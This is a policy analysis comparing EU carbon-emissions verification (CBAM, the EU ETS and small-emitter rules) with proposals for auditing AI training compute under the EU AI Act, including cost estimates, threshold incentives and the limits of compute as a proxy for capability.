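In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. A developer could also hide a large site underground or disguise it as another kind of building.

The hypothetical cluster would need about 16 MW, so a satellite image would probably reveal it. But the image would show only a building that could house such a cluster, and would look the same whether the chips were training a model, answering users' questions or standing idle. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks.

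The developer could also split its 16,000 chips among four sites of about 4 MW each. Scher and Thiergart expect such distributed training to make small clusters matter more, and they note that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 1 MW in five years.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An operator could also generate its own supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other activities for AI training. Classifiers that also use network and chip data have identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers trying to evade them.

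A regulator needs to know a test's false-positive rate to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose 1,000 sites draw enough power for a large run, and five of them are secretly training models. A test that catches 95% of those five but wrongly flags 5% of the other sites will produce about 50 false alarms and five correct ones. Those odds might justify asking a flagged site for its records, but not penalizing it.

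Chip sales are a better starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A regulator could track new chips from these suppliers, whereas the illegal CFC-11 came from producers the authorities had not known about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies to trace existing chips. It also suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, since a smelter's existing power supply could hide a cluster.

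Erben and colleagues suggest a map of large clusters, partly modelled on a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report clusters with a peak rate above 10^20 FLOP/s, six times the invented cluster's peak rate. A European register would have to start at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 3,200 H100 chips, to include every cluster that could cross the EU threshold within three months at 40% utilisation.

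## Verifying producers in other countries

A European register of large clusters would miss most of the world's computing capacity, because the EU cannot order a company to register a data centre in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The EU has the same problem with imported steel. Its inspectors have no right to enter a steelworks in India, yet since January 2026 importers have had to pay for the CO2 released in making the steel they import. The EU therefore lets foreign producers either hire an accredited verifier to check their emissions or leave their customers to pay based on a high default value.

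### How the border mechanism works

*Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) to stop production from moving to countries without a comparable carbon price. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They must now surrender one certificate for each tonne of CO2-equivalent released in making the goods, and the certificate price is tied to the price of EU ETS allowances. Importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

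The importer, or a customs representative acting for it, makes the declaration and needs authorisation from a member state. For goods imported in 2026, the main dates are:

- **1 September 2026:** accredited verifiers can start to register.
- **1 February 2027:** member states start to sell certificates.
- **30 September 2027:** importers file their first declarations and surrender the certificates.

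The foreign producer doesn't have to do anything, but if it wants its customers to use its own figures, it can register its plant with the Commission, calculate the emissions per tonne of each product and have the result verified. It must include the emissions from making inputs such as pig iron, even if it bought those inputs from another company. It can then give the same verified figures to all its European customers.

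The penalties fall on importers. An importer that surrenders too few certificates pays the same penalty per missing tonne as an operator in the EU ETS, and still owes the certificates. The authorities may reduce the penalty if the importer relied on false information from the producer or the verifier. The regulation sets no fine for the producer, so the main risk for a producer that lies is that its European customers will demand compensation or buy elsewhere.

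### Visits to foreign plants

CBAM verifiers need accreditation from a member state's accreditation body, as in the EU ETS. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551*, a firm based outside the EU can apply to any of these bodies, and a verifier with EU ETS accreditation can extend it to the corresponding CBAM goods. The lead auditor must speak English, and at least one auditor must understand the language of the plant's records.

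*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* requires the verifier to visit a plant in person in the first year the plant is verified. After that, the verifier can replace some visits with a video inspection or skip them if it can obtain all the evidence remotely and the plant has not changed significantly. It should still visit at least every two years, although the rules are looser for some plants that produce only electricity.

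In the EU ETS, a verifier normally needs the regulator's agreement to skip a site visit, but under CBAM the verifier decides alone. This saves time, but it removes a check in places where the EU has few other ways to find out what a plant emits.

The materiality level is 5% of each product's emissions per tonne, not 5% of the plant's total emissions. Suppose a steelworks emits 2 million tonnes of CO2 while making 500,000 tonnes of sheet for Europe and 500,000 tonnes of bars for its home market, and each product causes 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. If the producer attributes 1.6 tonnes to the sheet and 2.4 to the bars, its total is correct, but it has understated the emissions of its exports by a fifth. A verifier who applied the 5% to the plant's total could miss this.

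### The cost of a tonne of steel

The default value is the exporting country's average emissions per tonne of a product, plus a mark-up. If the EU has no reliable data for that country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne. For cement, iron and steel, aluminium and hydrogen, the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to GreenSutra's *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?* For fertilisers it is 1%.

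EU steelworks still receive some allowances free, so importers get a matching deduction. The cost per tonne of steel is

$$\text{Cost} = P \times (E - F \times B)$$

*P* is the certificate price, *E* is the verified or default emissions, *B* is a benchmark for free allocation, and *F* is the share of that allocation still available. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* (2025) lists *F* as 97.5% in 2026, 95% in 2027 and 90% in 2028.

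GreenSutra gives a default of 4.28 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per tonne of Indian hot-rolled flat steel, before the mark-up. The table compares this with verified emissions of 2.3 tonnes at a hypothetical plant. It uses a certificate price of €70 and a single benchmark of 1.4 tonnes, although the benchmarks for verified and default data can differ.

| Year | Default with mark-up (tonnes) | Cost with default | Cost with verified data | Saving |
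|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.71 | €234 | €65 | €169 |
| 2027 | 5.14 | €267 | €68 | €199 |
| 2028 | 5.56 | €301 | €73 | €228 |

If verification costs €30,000 a year, the savings on certificates cover it in 2026 once the plant exports about 180 tonnes to Europe. But the importer gets those savings while the producer pays the verifier, so the producer benefits only if it can charge more for its steel.

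The European Commission corrected the default values in July 2026. According to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law, the corrections include removing the columns that already contained the mark-up, because rounding could make them inconsistent. The CBAM registry now adds the mark-up.

### Importers below 50 tonnes

Importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of CBAM goods a year are exempt, but the exemption does not apply to hydrogen or electricity. Decerna, a British consultancy, reports that this frees about 90% of importers while keeping 99% of emissions in the system. According to the European Parliament's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, the exemption is expected to help mainly small firms and individuals. The Commission must check each year that the exemption covers no more than 1% of emissions.

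An importer that goes over the limit has to pay for the whole year's imports. With the default from the example, the charge on 51 tonnes of Indian steel would be about €11,900 in 2026, while 50 tonnes would be exempt. The authorities must disregard artificial arrangements for splitting imports to stay under the limit.

### Objections from producers and trading partners

A shortage of verifiers could make clean plants pay for emissions they did not cause. Verifiers could not register before September 2026, but any plant that wants to use its own 2026 figures needs a physical visit in time for the declarations in September 2027. The Commission opened accreditation to foreign firms partly to increase the supply of verifiers. Dünnenberger and colleagues advise governments to accredit verifiers domestically where possible. Domestic accreditation isn't enough for CBAM, but a European accreditation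 body can take it into account.

Steel companies have also questioned the default values. Eurometal's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values* reports that the Commission proposed phasing in the mark-ups to compensate for problems with the data. Several values changed after industry complaints, according to S&P Global's *EU CBAM committee approves revised default, benchmark carbon intensity values* (2025). The Commission must revise the values by December 2027.

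Producers worry about confidentiality too. A verification report shows how much a plant produced and which inputs it used, and a customer could use this information to negotiate a lower price. The Commission, national authorities and verifiers must observe professional secrecy, and a producer can keep its name and location out of the public part of the registry. But the secrecy requirement does not cover the importer, so the producer needs a confidentiality clause in its contract with the importer.

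Accurate verification does not prevent resource shuffling, in which producers send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Suppose two steelworks each make a million tonnes of steel, one emitting 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne and the other 2.5. If Europe used to buy half of each plant's output and now buys all of the cleaner plant's output instead, the emissions from making its imports fall from 2 million tonnes to 1.5 million, but the two plants still emit 4 million tonnes in total. The Commission must cover the problem in a report due before 2028, but the regulation contains no specific remedy for it. Supporters of CBAM reply that producers still gain by cleaning up a plant if European customers pay more for low-carbon steel.

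Several of the EU's trading partners object to the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) as a whole. India and China have criticised it as unfair to developing countries, and Russia started a dispute at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. The EU replies that it charges imports a carbon price equivalent to the one its own producers pay. This answers the charge of discrimination better than the complaint about administrative costs, which are a heavier burden for small producers in poor countries. The Commission has proposed extending CBAM to products made from the goods it already covers, according to the National Law Review.

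### A model trained abroad and sold in Europe

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement. The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model, but the Act's rules on these models give it no power to enter a data centre. The EU would therefore need the developer's cooperation to audit a training run abroad.

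The EU could obtain that cooperation the way it obtains steel data. Developers could submit a verified compute figure, and the EU would treat any model without one as over the threshold. The verifier could be a local firm accredited by a member state. This would need new legislation.

A developer that rents its chips would need the cloud company's permission for the visit. It should get this permission in the rental contract, because the cloud company has little reason to agree once the run has ended. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing any proprietary information. If the cloud company also does business in Europe, the EU has some leverage over it too.

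CBAM's timetable for visits would not work for training runs. A verifier can visit a steelworks after the year ends and still see the furnaces that produced the steel. The cluster in the hypothetical 16-day run might be doing other work by then, or its owner might have replaced some of the chips. The verifier should therefore first visit before or during the run, and could rely more on remote checks for later runs on the same cluster.

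The steel sheet example has a close equivalent in AI. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same foreign cluster, using 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for one that it will sell in Europe and 9 × 10^24 for one that it won't. If it swaps the two figures in its report, the cluster's total is still correct, but the European model appears to be below the threshold. The verifier would have to check which jobs contributed to which model, even though one of the models is outside the EU's jurisdiction.

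### Defaults for something that isn't sold by the tonne

A country's average emissions per tonne are a reasonable starting point for steel because its steelworks use a few similar processes. An average for AI models would be of very little use because their training compute varies so widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took more than ten times as much compute to train as DeepSeek's V3.

A mark-up would also have erratic effects. Adding 10% to the invented run's 8.85 × 10^24 FLOP gives 9.7 × 10^24, which is still below the EU threshold and triggers no new duties. Adding 20% gives 1.06 × 10^25, which crosses the threshold and triggers all the duties at once. A steel importer pays a little more with each increase in the mark-up and can respond by buying fewer tonnes, but a developer has no equivalent option because it can't supply Europe with only part of a model.

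A presumption that an unverified model exceeds the threshold would be easier to apply. It would give the developer of the invented run a good reason to allow an audit, but it would have no effect on a developer that already accepts that its model exceeds the threshold. To make that developer open its data centre, the EU would need fines or a credible threat to restrict the model.

Restricting a popular model would hurt European companies that depend on it. Importers can often replace one supplier's steel with another's, whereas a company that has built software around a model may need months to switch. The EU could make its threat of restriction more credible by applying it to the developer's next model, before European customers rely on it.

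Some developers might stay out of the EU market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming multimodal model in the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Market access also gives the EU little leverage over a model that a developer uses only internally, outside the EU.

### When a foreign government forbids the audit

A foreign government may see training logs as a matter of national security, especially if the same cluster is also used for military work. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a private verifier working for the AI Office, but a cautious developer might refuse access anyway.

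Under CBAM, a verifier can inspect a plant by video only if serious, extraordinary and unforeseeable circumstances outside the producer's control prevent a visit. If a visit is impossible for any other reason, the verifier cannot verify the plant, and importers have to use default emissions values. A permanent ban on foreign audits would hardly count as unforeseeable, so a government that imposed one would raise the cost of its own producers' exports.

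The same rule would be harsher for AI, because a developer that wanted to cooperate could face all the duties of a systemic-risk model if its government banned audits. But if the EU made an exception, governments could use such bans to protect their developers from scrutiny. A local verifier might solve this by examining the logs inside the country and sending the EU only the total and its opinion. The EU would then need some way to check that the verifier had not acted under government pressure.

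The United States has used market access to overcome this kind of obstacle. For years, its audit regulator could not fully inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Under a US law passed in December 2020, a company's shares would be banned from trading if the regulator could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the regulator announced that it had complete access. The threat of a ban worked partly because Chinese companies wanted American capital. The EU would have less leverage over the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American technology companies.

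## The cost of monitoring and lighter rules for small emitters

Plants in the EU ETS must pay for monitoring, which according to surveys costs large emitters a few cents per tonne and small ones several euros per tonne. The EU therefore has lighter rules for small plants. A compute regulator would also need lighter rules for small training runs, because a full audit could cost more than the run itself.

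### What firms spend

*Transaction costs for firms in the EU ETS* (Jaraitė, Convery and Di Maria, 2010) measured Irish firms' transaction costs in the system's pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007. The largest firms, which produced over half the emissions, spent an average of €0.05 per tonne. Small firms spent €2.02 per tonne, more than 18% of the allowance price at the time. These totals include staff time, equipment, consultants and trading, so MRV accounts for only part of them.

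*Transaction Costs of Upstream Versus Downstream Pricing of CO2 Emissions* (Coria and Jaraitė, 2018) reports MRV costs separately. It uses a survey of Swedish firms about their costs in 2012, to which 107 firms in the EU ETS replied. The table gives medians for staff time and outside services. The survey grouped firms by their share of Sweden's verified emissions, and the group limits in tonnes are approximate conversions from those shares.

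| Annual emissions (tonnes) | Cost per year | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18,500 | €10,600 | €6.96 |
| 18,500 to 185,000 | €19,600 | €0.45 |
| Over 185,000 | €39,100 | €0.10 |

The typical large emitter spent less than four times as much as the typical small one, but the small one paid about 70 times as much per tonne. Only eight large emitters answered, so their figures are the least certain.

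The cost per tonne varies greatly with the choice of average. The Swedish firms' average cost, including equipment, divided by their average emissions is about €0.38 per tonne. The median firm paid €2.49 per tonne. The mean of the firms' costs per tonne was €38, because a few had high costs and hardly any emissions.

Coria and Jaraitė cite averages of only €0.04 to €0.08 per tonne from three earlier studies. These are the Irish study, Heindl's survey of German companies, *Transaction costs and tradable permits* (2012), and King, Pye and Davison's report for the UK government, *Assessing the cost to UK operators of compliance with the EU ETS* (2010). Coria and Jaraitė suggest that these averages were low because firms had not yet hired all the staff they needed in the system's first years. Heindl's later paper, *The Impact of Administrative Transaction Costs in the EU Emissions Trading System*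 (2017), again found considerable economies of scale.

The newest figures come from other kinds of monitoring. EDF Europe's *Carbon Limits analysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Carbon Limits that complying with the EU's methane rules would cost oil and gas producers between 0.03% and 0.6% of the value of their production. EDF Europe campaigns for methane regulation, so it has an interest in a low estimate. It expects costs to fall once producers have installed their meters, whereas the Swedish survey found higher costs than the studies from the system's early years.

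Dünnenberger and colleagues write that smaller emitters pay markedly more per tonne, and cite Vanderheyden, Gayot and Van den Broeck (2026), *What monitoring, reporting & verification (MRV) systems can reduce costs*. That paper modelled a hypothetical project to store carbon in the soil of 20 Belgian farms, so the Irish and Swedish surveys are better evidence for the claim. The model does show how farms can save by sharing a fixed cost. An outside audit costs the project €1,250, or €62.50 per farm, but a farmer working alone would pay the full amount.

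### A small plant and a large one

A simple formula reproduces the pattern in the surveys. If a plant pays a fixed amount *F* each year plus *v* for each tonne it emits, its cost per tonne is

$$\frac{F}{E} + v$$

where *E* is its annual emissions. Suppose *F* is €10,000 and *v* is €0.06, and an allowance costs €70:

| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes) | 5,000 | 500,000 |
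| MRV cost per year | €10,300 | €40,000 |
| MRV cost per tonne | €2.06 | €0.08 |
| MRV cost as a share of the allowance price | 2.9% | 0.1% |

The small plant pays 26 times as much per tonne for MRV. If allowances cost €10, MRV would add 21% to the plant's carbon price. Allowances now cost more, so that percentage is lower, but the plant still spends just as much on MRV.

### Lighter rules in the EU

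An installation that emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year can stay in the EU ETS under simplified monitoring rules. Its operator can submit a simpler monitoring plan without the uncertainty and risk assessments, use the lowest accuracy tier, and calculate fuel use from purchase records. The operator doesn't have to report on improvements that the verifier recommends, but still needs a verifier and has to surrender allowances. Installations that emit nitrous oxide can't use these rules.

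Member states can also let small installations leave. The ETS Directive provides two routes:

| | Article 27 | Article 27a |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in each of the previous three years | Below 25,000 tonnes | Below 2,500 tonnes |
| Extra limit for fuel-burning plants | Below 35 MW | None |
| Others that can leave | Hospitals | Backup units that run for no more than 300 hours a year |
| Measures to achieve equivalent emission cuts | Required | Not required |
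| Monitoring | Enough to show that the plant stays below the limit | The same, in simplified form |

A plant that exceeds its limit has to return to the system.

The UK used Article 27 while it was in the EU ETS. According to guidance from SEPA, Scotland's environmental regulator, operators that had opted out still reported their emissions every year, but could verify them themselves. The UK's own trading system has kept both routes. The UK government's *Report on the functioning of the UK carbon market for 2024* explains that small emitters receive emissions targets and don't have to surrender allowances. Plants that emit less than 2,500 tonnes don't need a permit, but they must monitor their emissions and tell the regulator if they exceed the limit.

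### What leaves with the small emitters

Small plants are numerous but emit little. When the European Commission proposed an opt-out in 2008, with a limit of 10,000 tonnes, it estimated that about 4,200 installations could leave. These made up well over a third of the system's installations but produced only about 0.7% of its emissions. In the Swedish survey, the median firm emitted 4,760 tonnes and the average firm about 70,000, so the smaller half of the firms produced at most about 3.4% of the total.

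If all 4,200 installations had understated their emissions by a tenth, the error would have been only 0.07% of the system's total. The loss of the carbon price matters more, because Article 27a removes it without requiring a replacement, and equivalent measures under Article 27 may be weaker in practice.

An opt-out can also cost a country more than it saves. DECC (2012), then the UK's energy ministry, estimated that letting small emitters and hospitals opt out would make businesses £39.2 million better off but leave the country £33 million worse off overall. This implies losses of about £72 million outside business, some of which may have been allowance revenue that the Treasury would no longer receive. Five months earlier, DECC had estimated the gain to businesses at £81.6 million, so the savings were also hard to predict.

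An exempt plant that emits 2,400 tonnes saves about €10,000 on monitoring and up to €168,000 on allowances, so a slightly larger plant has a strong reason to understate its emissions. A regulator can reduce that incentive by simplifying the paperwork while keeping the carbon price, as the EU does for plants that stay in the system.

### What a compute audit might cost

No regulator has audited training compute in this way, so any estimate of the cost depends on its assumptions. The estimate below is for the hypothetical training run on 16,000 chips. It assumes the same verifier hours and rate of repeat audits as the earlier calculation of a levy on developers.

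| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 500 hours at €200 | €100,000 |
| Repeat audits | Half of all audits, averaged over every report | €50,000 |
| Rerunning part of the training | Two hours on 16,000 chips at €2 per chip-hour | €64,000 |
| Developer's own staff | 600 hours at €150 | €90,000 |
| Independent storage of logs | Fixed fee | €20,000 |
| **Total** | | **€324,000** |

Renting the chips for the run would cost about €12.3 million, so the audit would add 2.6% to that. DeepSeek put the rental cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, and Stanford University's AI Index estimated $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If a euro is worth about a dollar, the audit would cost roughly 6% of what DeepSeek's run did and 0.2% of what Meta's did.

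Most of the audit's cost is fixed, as is most of the cost of monitoring a power station. The next table applies the same €324,000 to runs of different sizes, assuming each chip costs €2 an hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the chips | Audit as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | €0.14 million | 233% |
| 10^24 | €1.4 million | 23% |
| 8.85 × 10^24 (the invented run) | €12.3 million | 2.6% |
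| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | €62 million | 0.5% |

A small training run would need a shorter rerun, but even with no rerun, the audit would cost more than training the smallest model in the table. A full audit of every general-purpose model would therefore be hard to justify.

### How many models would need one

Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covers more than that. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted over 30 publicly announced models above it, although some were older and no longer counted as advanced.

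Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. There were about 30 in mid-2025, so the forecast implies roughly 20 to 80 new models a year. At €324,000 each, audits would cost the industry between €6.5 million and €26 million a year.

The industry could afford that, but finding the auditors would be harder. At 750 verifier hours per model, including repeat audits, 80 models would take 60,000 hours, or the work of about 37 people. The estimates for verifiers and regulators in earlier sections were based on ten reports a year, so they would be far too low.

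Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary as technology develops. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover only 14 to 16 models a year, close to the number Erben and colleagues recommend. However, a developer might not know before training whether a competitor's run had moved the threshold.

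### A light regime for compute

A developer far below the threshold can prove that it is below without measuring utilisation. As with missing logs, the regulator can count every chip-hour at the peak rate, here the highest for any number format. An H100 chip can perform up to about 7.2 × 10^18 operations an hour with 8-bit numbers, so reaching 10^25 FLOP takes at least 1.39 million chip-hours. A developer that rents 4,000 of these chips for 14 days has 1.34 million chip-hours, so it can't use more than 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trained with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, it would use about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

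Developers that pass this test could follow a much shorter set of rules:

- They declare the number and type of chips, the dates of the run, and any model they built on.
- Their cloud company confirms the chip-hours. Developers with their own data centres supply purchase invoices and electricity bills.
- They keep their scheduler logs and invoices for five years, but don't need an approved monitoring plan or a verifier.
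- The regulator checks one declaration in 20 at random.
- They notify the regulator before extending a run beyond the limit.

The total must include the compute behind any base model, and the rules against splitting a run must still apply. If preparing the declaration took 20 hours and a random check took 40, the average cost would be about €3,400, or 0.1% of the cost of renting the chips. The regime would not find a cluster that the developer hid, but neither would a full audit of declared clusters.

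Some emissions regulators already collect reports from firms too small for their main rules. Dünnenberger and colleagues note that Quebec requires firms to report once they emit 10,000 tonnes, but to join its carbon market only once they emit 25,000. Alberta also requires reports from 10,000 tonnes, but its carbon price is compulsory only from 100,000.

Sweden's carbon tax offers some support for using cloud companies' records and random checks. Sweden collects the tax from firms that sell or store fuel, and its tax agency audits them at random. Coria and Jaraitė compared MRV costs at 59 firms subject to both the tax and the EU ETS. The firms spent an average of €16,700 on MRV for the tax and €34,100 for the EU ETS. Verification made up 12% of the MRV cost for the tax and 31% for the EU ETS. However, the tax covers only fuel, so part of the saving comes from having less to measure.

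The same firms apparently saved little by monitoring for both systems at once. They reported to two agencies in different units and at different times. A developer that has to satisfy the EU, California and New York could face the same duplication unless the regulators agree to accept one set of records.

### Staff time, delay and secrets

Developers could object that the demands on their staff would be a bigger problem than the fees. The Swedish data partly support this objection. The 59 firms spent 57% of their EU ETS costs on their own staff's time and 39% on outside services, and an average firm in the whole sample used 39 working days a year. The compute estimate assumes 75 days. Developers could easily pay for those days, but the engineers who understand the logs may be the ones they most need for their next model.

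Delay could cost much more, since leaving 16,000 chips idle at €2 per chip-hour costs €768,000 a day. Stopping the cluster for ten hours would about double the cost of an audit. A regulator should therefore let training continue while the verifier works. The verifier could check most of the run before it ended, leaving only the last few days to examine before release. It could do the rerun on a smaller cluster over a longer period.

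The risk of leaking trade secrets is harder to price. If a leak would cost a developer €500 million, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would add €500,000 to the expected cost of an audit, more than all the items in the estimate. Nobody knows the probability, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate it. The verifier could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only its own conclusions.

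These objections are strongest for runs near the threshold, where a verifier needs to see utilisation data and perhaps the training code. They have little force against the light regime, which requires facts that the cloud company already knows. A developer could avoid a full audit by planning a run small enough to pass the chip-hour test.

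## Where the comparison between emissions and compute fails

The case for auditing training compute in the way that regulators audit emissions is an argument from analogy with four premises:

1. Compute, like CO2, is a physical quantity that people can count.
2. Someone other than the firm that reports the figure can check it.
3. Developers have the same kind of incentive to understate their figures as emitters do.
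4. The figure measures the thing that the law is trying to control.

None of the four holds as well for compute as it does for emissions, and the last is the weakest.

### Whether operations can be counted like tonnes

A tonne of CO2 contains the same amount of carbon whichever furnace produced it, but floating-point operations are less uniform. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers counts as one operation, and so does multiplying two 16-bit numbers, although a chip can typically do the 16-bit multiplication twice as fast. Erben and colleagues think a regulator can ignore this difference because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format.

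This becomes harder to defend when each number is stored in very few bits. BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit, replaces multiplications with simpler operations such as additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual six operations per parameter per token could fall to as few as 0.16 for such a model. On that basis, a BitNet version of the invented run's 200-billion-parameter model would count as about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 8.85 × 10^24. But they get 0.16 by dividing six by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces energy use. A literal count of the additions would be much higher.

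Sparse models cause a similar problem. Erben and colleagues would not count operations that a chip skips because a parameter is zero, but the higher of the H100's two peak rates includes them. A developer could therefore report the same run as 6 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on which convention it followed.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because the model alternates between generating attempts and learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each practice move and 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the practice games would shrink the total by a factor of about 540. Erben and colleagues count the practice games because the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been of little use for training another model. They would leave out the compute used to generate data that any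 developer could reuse, even though recital 111 of the AI Act mentions synthetic data. Under this approach, a developer could lower its total by generating practice material with an older model and storing it.

Generation and training can also share a chip, and current software can't measure the utilisation of each separately. If one uses 8-bit numbers and the other 16-bit, Erben and colleagues recommend applying the 8-bit peak rate to both. If the chip splits its time equally between them at the same utilisation, this would overstate the total compute by a third.

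Emissions accounting also relies on conventions, such as counting sustainable biomass as zero and converting other gases into CO2-equivalent. Those conventions last for years, while a new training method can make a rule for counting compute obsolete within months. A verifier can count compute once someone has set the rules, but would have to know which version applied to each training run.

### Gas bills and the developer's own logs

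A power station usually buys its gas from another company, which measures the gas and wants to be paid for all of it. The station can burn each cubic metre only once, so an auditor can use the bills to calculate the most it could have emitted in a year.

A developer that owns its chips has no equivalent bill. An invoice for 16,000 chips like those in the invented run would show that they could perform about 10^27 operations in five years at 40% utilisation, enough for 100 runs at the EU threshold, but it would not show which runs took place. The developer does use up electricity, but the supplier's bill doesn't show what it was used for. The remaining evidence is mostly logs written by the developer's own software on its own machines. Outsiders cannot check these against a measured total, as they can check emissions reports against measurements of the atmosphere.

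Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. He considers cloud companies' billing records good enough to use today. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover developers' private data centres.

This matters because some of the largest clusters are private. Meta announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, and xAI's cluster in Memphis had 100,000 by July 2024. The second premise is reasonable for a developer that rents chips from an unrelated company but fails for many of the developers a regulator would most want to check.

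### A price per tonne and a single line

An operator that hides *h* tonnes at a price of *p* gains

$$G_{\text{operator}} = p \times h$$

A developer that used *C* operations, more than the threshold *T*, and hides *h* of them gains

$$G_{\text{developer}} = \begin{cases} B & \text{if } C - h \le T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *B* is the value of avoiding the duties.

A power station operator can gain by hiding even a small share of its emissions. If a station emits 500,000 tonnes and the operator hides 1% of them, it saves €350,000 at €70 a tonne, and the gap is within the error that even the strictest monitoring tier allows. An AI developer that is 10% over a compute threshold gains nothing unless it hides the whole excess, which gives an auditor more to find.

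Every plant under the EU ETS would save money by understating its emissions by 30%, but few AI developers would be close enough to the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold to benefit from understating their compute by that much. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 of them will exceed 10^26, which leaves 84 in between. If those 84 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, developers could get about 13 of them below the threshold by understating compute by 30% or less.

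Developers can also legally avoid the duties. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. By the scaling law that relates a model's prediction error to compute, this 6% cut would raise the error by only about 0.3%. The model would be almost as capable, but the developer would escape every duty that depends on the threshold, and a verifier would correctly approve its report. In contrast, when an operator cuts its emissions by 6%, the climate benefits in proportion.

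A moving threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known run, could reward exaggeration, so verifiers would have to check for overstatement as well as understatement. Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers might choose what to disclose to influence the threshold. If a developer's largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and it claimed 8 × 10^26, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25, and any of its models trained with an amount of compute between those two thresholds would no longer be covered.

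### Compute as a stand-in for capability

A tonne of CO2 does the same harm to the climate wherever it is emitted, so Christoph can count the roughly 47% fall in emissions covered by the EU ETS as a success in itself. A similar fall in training compute might not make anyone safer, because lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which are only a rough guide to its risks.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. She points out that none of the policies justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that larger models tend to produce toxic text or leak private data even when trained with far less compute than that. She also lists small models that outperform much larger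 ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, beats Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters.

That comparison overstates the gap because it uses parameter counts rather than compute. With the developers' published token counts, the parameter-based formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B, so Llama 3 8B, the better model, used about a fifth as much compute. BLOOM, another large model that Hooker describes as outclassed, used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Llama 3 8B. Her conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the model sizes suggest.

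Improvements in training efficiency provide better evidence. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate has continued since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer in late 2026 could match the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024 with about 10^24 FLOP. The plausible range of halving times gives about 2.4 × 10^23 to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, all well below the Act's threshold of 10^25.

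Erben and colleagues respond to each of Hooker's points. They accept that smaller models will catch up, but note that the Commission can designate a capable model regardless of how much compute it was trained with. They add that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, so the most advanced models should still be those trained with the most compute. They would use the threshold to find those models, and recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year.

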